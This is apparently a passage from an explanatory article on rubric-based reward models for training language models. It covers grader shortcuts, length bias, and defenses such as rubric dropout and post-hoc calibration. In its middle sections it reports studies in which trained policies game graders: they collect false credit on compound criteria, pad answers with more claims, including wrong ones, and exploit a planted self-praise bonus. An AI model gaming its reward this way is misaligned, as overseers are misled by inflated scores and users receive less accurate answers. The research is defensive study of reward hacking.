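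A grader's verdict can be partly predictable from the criterion alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found signs of this in two sets of rubrics and warns that judges may be taking shortcuts. Some predictability is expected, though, because responses fail demanding criteria more often than easy ones. A company could check whether a grader relies on a criterion's wording by giving it responses that clearly meet a demanding criterion.

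### Policies that exploit a rubric

Random grading mistakes would mostly add noise. Training makes a grader's mistakes more serious, because the policy learns to write the kinds of response that the grader wrongly credits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward is essentially the weight of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the total weight. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a response that meets the first and last earns 0.7.

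They trained one set of policies with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they asked three leading models whether the policy deserved the credit it had newly gained on each criterion. The table shows the share of that credit, by weight, that all three rejected.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
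| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent improvement was false credit. On HealthBench, which wasn't part of the training, this policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, a criterion required several things and the grader gave credit when the response met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited a claim or a supporting point that the response never stated. In the rest, it accepted something on the same topic that wasn't specific enough. Rubric writers could probably prevent some of the first kind by splitting compound criteria.

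A better grader can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the model it started from. They chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored higher for completeness (+1.07) but lower for accuracy (−0.85), relevance (−1.10) and especially concision (−2.91).

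The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. It's easy to list the facts a good medical answer should mention, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant thing it might add. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. The researchers didn't test whether changing the weights would fix this. The judges that worked without rubrics were also language models with their own biases, so their overall verdict shouldn't count as the truth. But under guidelines like NVIDIA's, which require annotators to weigh the impact of errors, a loss of accuracy would presumably be a serious fault.

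Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploitation by adding a known flaw to a grader:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a response contained a particular feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 if it didn't. Across four features and two datasets, the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In the worst case on medical questions, training without the bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A grader's natural biases are probably weaker than a bonus of half a point, so ordinary training may not do as much damage.

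The policy took between 68 and 478 training steps to start exploiting the bonus. It tended to start sooner when responses with the feature were also more likely to do the task well, since training then rewarded both. This makes a feature like length especially risky, because longer answers are often more complete.

Researchers have proposed several defenses. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They give the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are under the policy without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks, and when it stopped shrinking, true progress had usually stopped too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on the same criteria each time. Leaving out 30–50% worked best.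 *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair defective rubrics before training. Dropout can't supply a missing criterion, so a company whose rubrics barely penalize errors would need to repair them first.

Gaebler and colleagues haven't tested their rubric under this kind of pressure. Their method picks from existing responses, so the policy can't learn new ways to raise its score. They acknowledge that stronger optimization might lead to exploitation.

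### Removing one known bias instead

A company that already has a learned reward model could keep it and remove only the bias it knows about. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) does this without retraining. It assumes that the reward is the sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = true reward + bias(length of y)

The method estimates the bias at a given length by averaging the rewards of responses of about that length. It then subtracts this average from each response's score.

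This works if longer responses are no better on average than shorter ones. In the earlier example, where the reward model had a weight of 2.02 on the guidelines and 0.92 on length, the response that the guidelines favored was longer in half the pairs. Longer responses therefore score 0.92 points higher on average, and subtracting the averages removes exactly that difference.

Suppose instead that the favored response is longer in 80% of pairs, perhaps because thorough answers tend to be long. Longer responses then score 2.13 points higher on average (0.92 + 0.6 × 2.02), but part of that gap is credit they deserve. Subtracting all of it overcorrects and creates a bias toward short answers. If two drafts follow the guidelines equally well, the shorter one wins by 1.21 points. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested seem to have had a similar problem.

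*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the correction into training. A second model learns to predict the reward from length, and the reward model then trains on

loss = |correlation between the reward and that prediction| + Bradley-Terry loss

The first term penalizes any link between reward and length, even when longer answers are better. The second term still pushes the reward model to match annotators' choices, so long answers should keep some of the credit they deserve.

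Both methods require the company to know which bias to remove, so neither would have caught the stereotyped job recommendations unless someone had thought to look for them. A rubric can block biases that nobody suspected, but it also leaves out any good qualities missing from its written criteria. Those qualities could matter a lot in creative writing, since the written criteria in the study by Spangher and colleagues missed much of what predicted votes on short stories. A corrected reward model keeps whatever it learned about such qualities, along with any other biases. Gaebler and colleagues compared their rubric only with uncorrected reward models, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage would remain against a neural model with the gender bias removed.

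The choice between written rules and a learned reward probably depends on how definite the guidelines are. For a rule about when to refuse or how to phrase a refusal, a grader can check most of what matters, and a company can revise the rule without collecting new labels. For the overall quality of an essay or a story, a learned reward with its known biases reduced is likely to capture more of what matters. OpenAI's formula combines the two by adding a rule-based score to an ordinary reward model's score. But the sum keeps that model's biases, so a company would still need to correct the model's bias toward longer responses and check that its graders don't share it.
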